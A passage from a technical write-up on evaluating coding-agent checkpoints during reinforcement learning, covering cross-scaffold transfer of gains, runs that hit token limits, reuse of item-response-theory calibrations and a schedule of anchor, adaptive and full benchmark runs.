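$$(\theta_{\text{late},X} - \theta_{\text{early},X}) - (\theta_{\text{late},Y} - \theta_{\text{early},Y})$$

The result is zero if training helped equally in both setups. It combines four estimates, so if each has a standard error of 0.3 logits, the result has a standard error of 0.6. With 100 tasks per test, each of which the model has a 50% chance of solving, the result's standard error falls to 0.4. If the extra gain in X comes only from tasks that use a particular tool, it is a task-specific shift.

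In most published results, part of the gain from training in one scaffold carries over to others. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports a model whose pass rate rose from 32.5% to 46.0% in the scaffold used for its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In two scaffolds it had not trained in, the rate rose from 11.4% to 14.7% (OpenClaw) and from 12.2% to 16.8% (Codex). Because the starting rates differ, the gains are better compared in log-odds than in percentage points. In log-odds they are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.37, so roughly half to two thirds of the improvement carried over.

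Bai and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model in two ways, once in a single scaffold and once in 18:

| Scaffold used for testing | Trained in one scaffold | Trained in 18 scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| The single training scaffold | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| 18 custom scaffolds new to both models | 48.1% | 58.6% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 49.6% |

A developer who tested these models only in the single training scaffold would rate them as equally able. The model trained in one scaffold still improved in others, starting from 34.8% in the new custom scaffolds and 37.6% in Claude Code.

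Other comparisons are less clear. Du and colleagues compared KAT-Coder with the model it was built from. KAT-Coder scored 3.4 points higher in Claude Code but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands, a difference that chance could explain on 500 tasks. *Harness-S* (2026) reports that its model scored lower in Claude Code and OpenClaw than in its training scaffold, but those scaffolds may suit the tasks less well. The largest gap is in *Orchard* (2026), where models solved 53.5–57.9% of tasks in the scaffold used for training and 19.0–28.0% in a different one. Those models appear to have learned by imitating recorded runs, which may make a model more dependent on one format than reinforcement learning does.

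Training can also change the relative difficulty of tasks. In Du and colleagues' Claude Code training run, the observed success rate rose on 1,135 training tasks and fell on 471. The falls are weak evidence that any task became harder, because the median fall was only one attempt in eight. Two sets of eight attempts would typically differ by one or two passes even if the model's chance of passing a task stayed at 50%. Tasks used in training may also become easier for that model alone, so anchor tasks should stay out of the training data. Du and colleagues kept whole code repositories separate for this reason.

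### Runs that grow until they reach a limit

A token limit that was generous at the start of training can become tight later. In the OpenHands training run, the average response grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens under a limit of 200,000, mainly because the model took more turns. In Claude Code, it grew only from about 41,000 to 51,000. In the token-limit model described earlier, longer runs lower the ceiling most on tasks with long solutions. Later checkpoints may therefore improve on short tasks but get worse on long ones, which would make overall progress appear to slow.

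Du and colleagues found signs of this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Between the first and last tests in the OpenHands run, the share of attempts that used up their budget while repeating themselves rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. The share solved still rose, from 63.8% to 68.6%. A larger budget wouldn't necessarily have helped, because a model stuck in a loop may just repeat itself for longer. The repetitive attempts were identified by a simple rule based on repetition in the logs, so their share is also uncertain.

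Rerunning with a higher limit the attempts that reached the old one would separate the two explanations. If they pass, the limit caused the failures, and if they keep looping, the checkpoint has a real weakness. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 10 steps to 75 raised one fine-tuned checkpoint's score on a method-writing test from 39.6 to 63.5. That test limited steps instead of tokens and covered only one checkpoint, so it doesn't show that a limit becomes tighter during training.

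### Applying difficulties from other models

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) reused calibrations across many checkpoints, but with ordinary questions instead of agent tasks. For each of six benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, they fitted the two-parameter model to results from 102 language models, excluding the six models they wanted to track and those models' close relatives. They then froze the difficulties and discriminations and used them in adaptive tests of 61 to 94 checkpoints from the pre-training of each of the six models. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training.

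To measure validity, they checked how well ranks from one benchmark predicted ranks on another that tests the same ability. For example, HellaSwag and WinoGrande both test common sense. To measure variance, they used the total variation of the scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from n successive checkpoints:

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\times\frac{\sum_t |x_{t+1}-x_t|}{|x_n-x_1|}$$

A curve that only rises has a value of about 1, and a curve that zigzags has a higher one. Lower is better for both measures:

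| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 100 questions | Variation, 10 questions | Variation, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, share correct | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Random questions, IRT ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive questions, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

With 100 questions, most of the improvement in validity comes from the old item parameters, and most of the drop in variation comes from choosing questions adaptively. So difficulties from other models were useful even for partly trained ones. But a smooth curve can be wrong, because a ceiling that affects every checkpoint equally lowers the curve without making it zigzag. Ordinary questions also involve no tool calls or long runs, so these results are little evidence about the problems specific to agents.

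The adaptive test was particularly useful late in training. In the last 30% of one model's training, its share of correct answers on HellaSwag stopped rising, but its estimated ability kept increasing. However, the old calibration can't distinguish between checkpoints that have surpassed all 102 models, because the questions none of those models answered correctly have essentially the same maximum difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the calibration regularly.

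### How much history a calibration needs

She and Lin calibrated their test on earlier runs of the same data-analysis agent instead of on other models. They compared ten calibration windows, all ending on Day 28, and used each to build fixed tests for the 287 runs of the next 24 days. These are the average errors for the longest and shortest windows:

| Calibration data | Error with 100 questions | Error with 200 questions |
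|---|---|---|
| Days 1–28, 287 runs | 2.65 points | 1.40 points |
| Day 28 only, 14 runs | 2.19 points | 1.41 points |

Across the ten windows, the error with 200 questions stayed between 1.35 and 1.59 points, so a longer history had no consistent benefit. With only 14 runs, each difficulty estimate has a standard error of at least 0.53 logits. The fixed test works with estimates this rough, but they would probably harm an adaptive test more.

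Every window ends on the same day, so the comparison shows how much history is enough but not how long a calibration stays valid. She and Lin suggest that the agent may have changed little from day to day, which is less likely for a model in the middle of reinforcement learning. Calibrating on the first week alone and predicting each later week would better test how long a calibration lasts.

### A schedule for testing checkpoints

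*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a practical routine. It tests 100 fixed tasks from SWE-bench Verified four times each, after every 10 steps of an 80-step training run. It also uses a separate set of 638 tasks with a limit of 150 tool calls instead of 80. Many of the 100 fixed tasks are ones the starting model solves about half the time. If the model improves by 2 logits, each of these will provide less than half the original information. Adding some adaptive tasks avoids this problem:

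| When | What to run | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The full benchmark with the starting model | Whether the old calibration fits this configuration |
| Every checkpoint | The same 20 anchor tasks and 25 adaptive tasks, always in the fixed configuration | The trend in ability, unreadable tool calls and runs that hit a limit |
| First, middle and last checkpoints | 100 fixed tasks in both the training scaffold and a second one | Gains that depend on the scaffold |
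| When more than 5% of runs hit a limit | Those runs again with twice the limit | A ceiling caused by the budget |
| When ability has risen 1 logit since the last full run | The full benchmark | Errors in the predicted score and tasks that have become solvable |

The thresholds of 5% and 1 logit are only reasonable starting points. A 45-task test of this kind has a standard error of about 0.33 logits, so a rise of 1 logit is unlikely to be due to chance. Measuring the rise from the last full run also detects slow progress. After a sudden fall, the evaluator should read the logs before starting a full run, because the cause may be a broken parser or failed setup.

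Ndzomga likewise reserves full runs for the start, for drift checks and for major changes in capability. A full run can show that the short test's prediction was wrong, but re-estimating the difficulties requires running other models in the same configuration. With 20 checkpoints, a bank of 500 tasks and three full runs, the schedule needs about 3,000 task runs, plus any repeats with a larger limit. Testing every checkpoint in full would take 10,000.

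The number of tasks running in parallel should also stay the same. Du and colleagues tested one starting checkpoint four times with different amounts of parallel work, and the scores differed by up to 2.4 points. After they excluded tasks lost to test system failures, the scores differed by at most 0.8 points.
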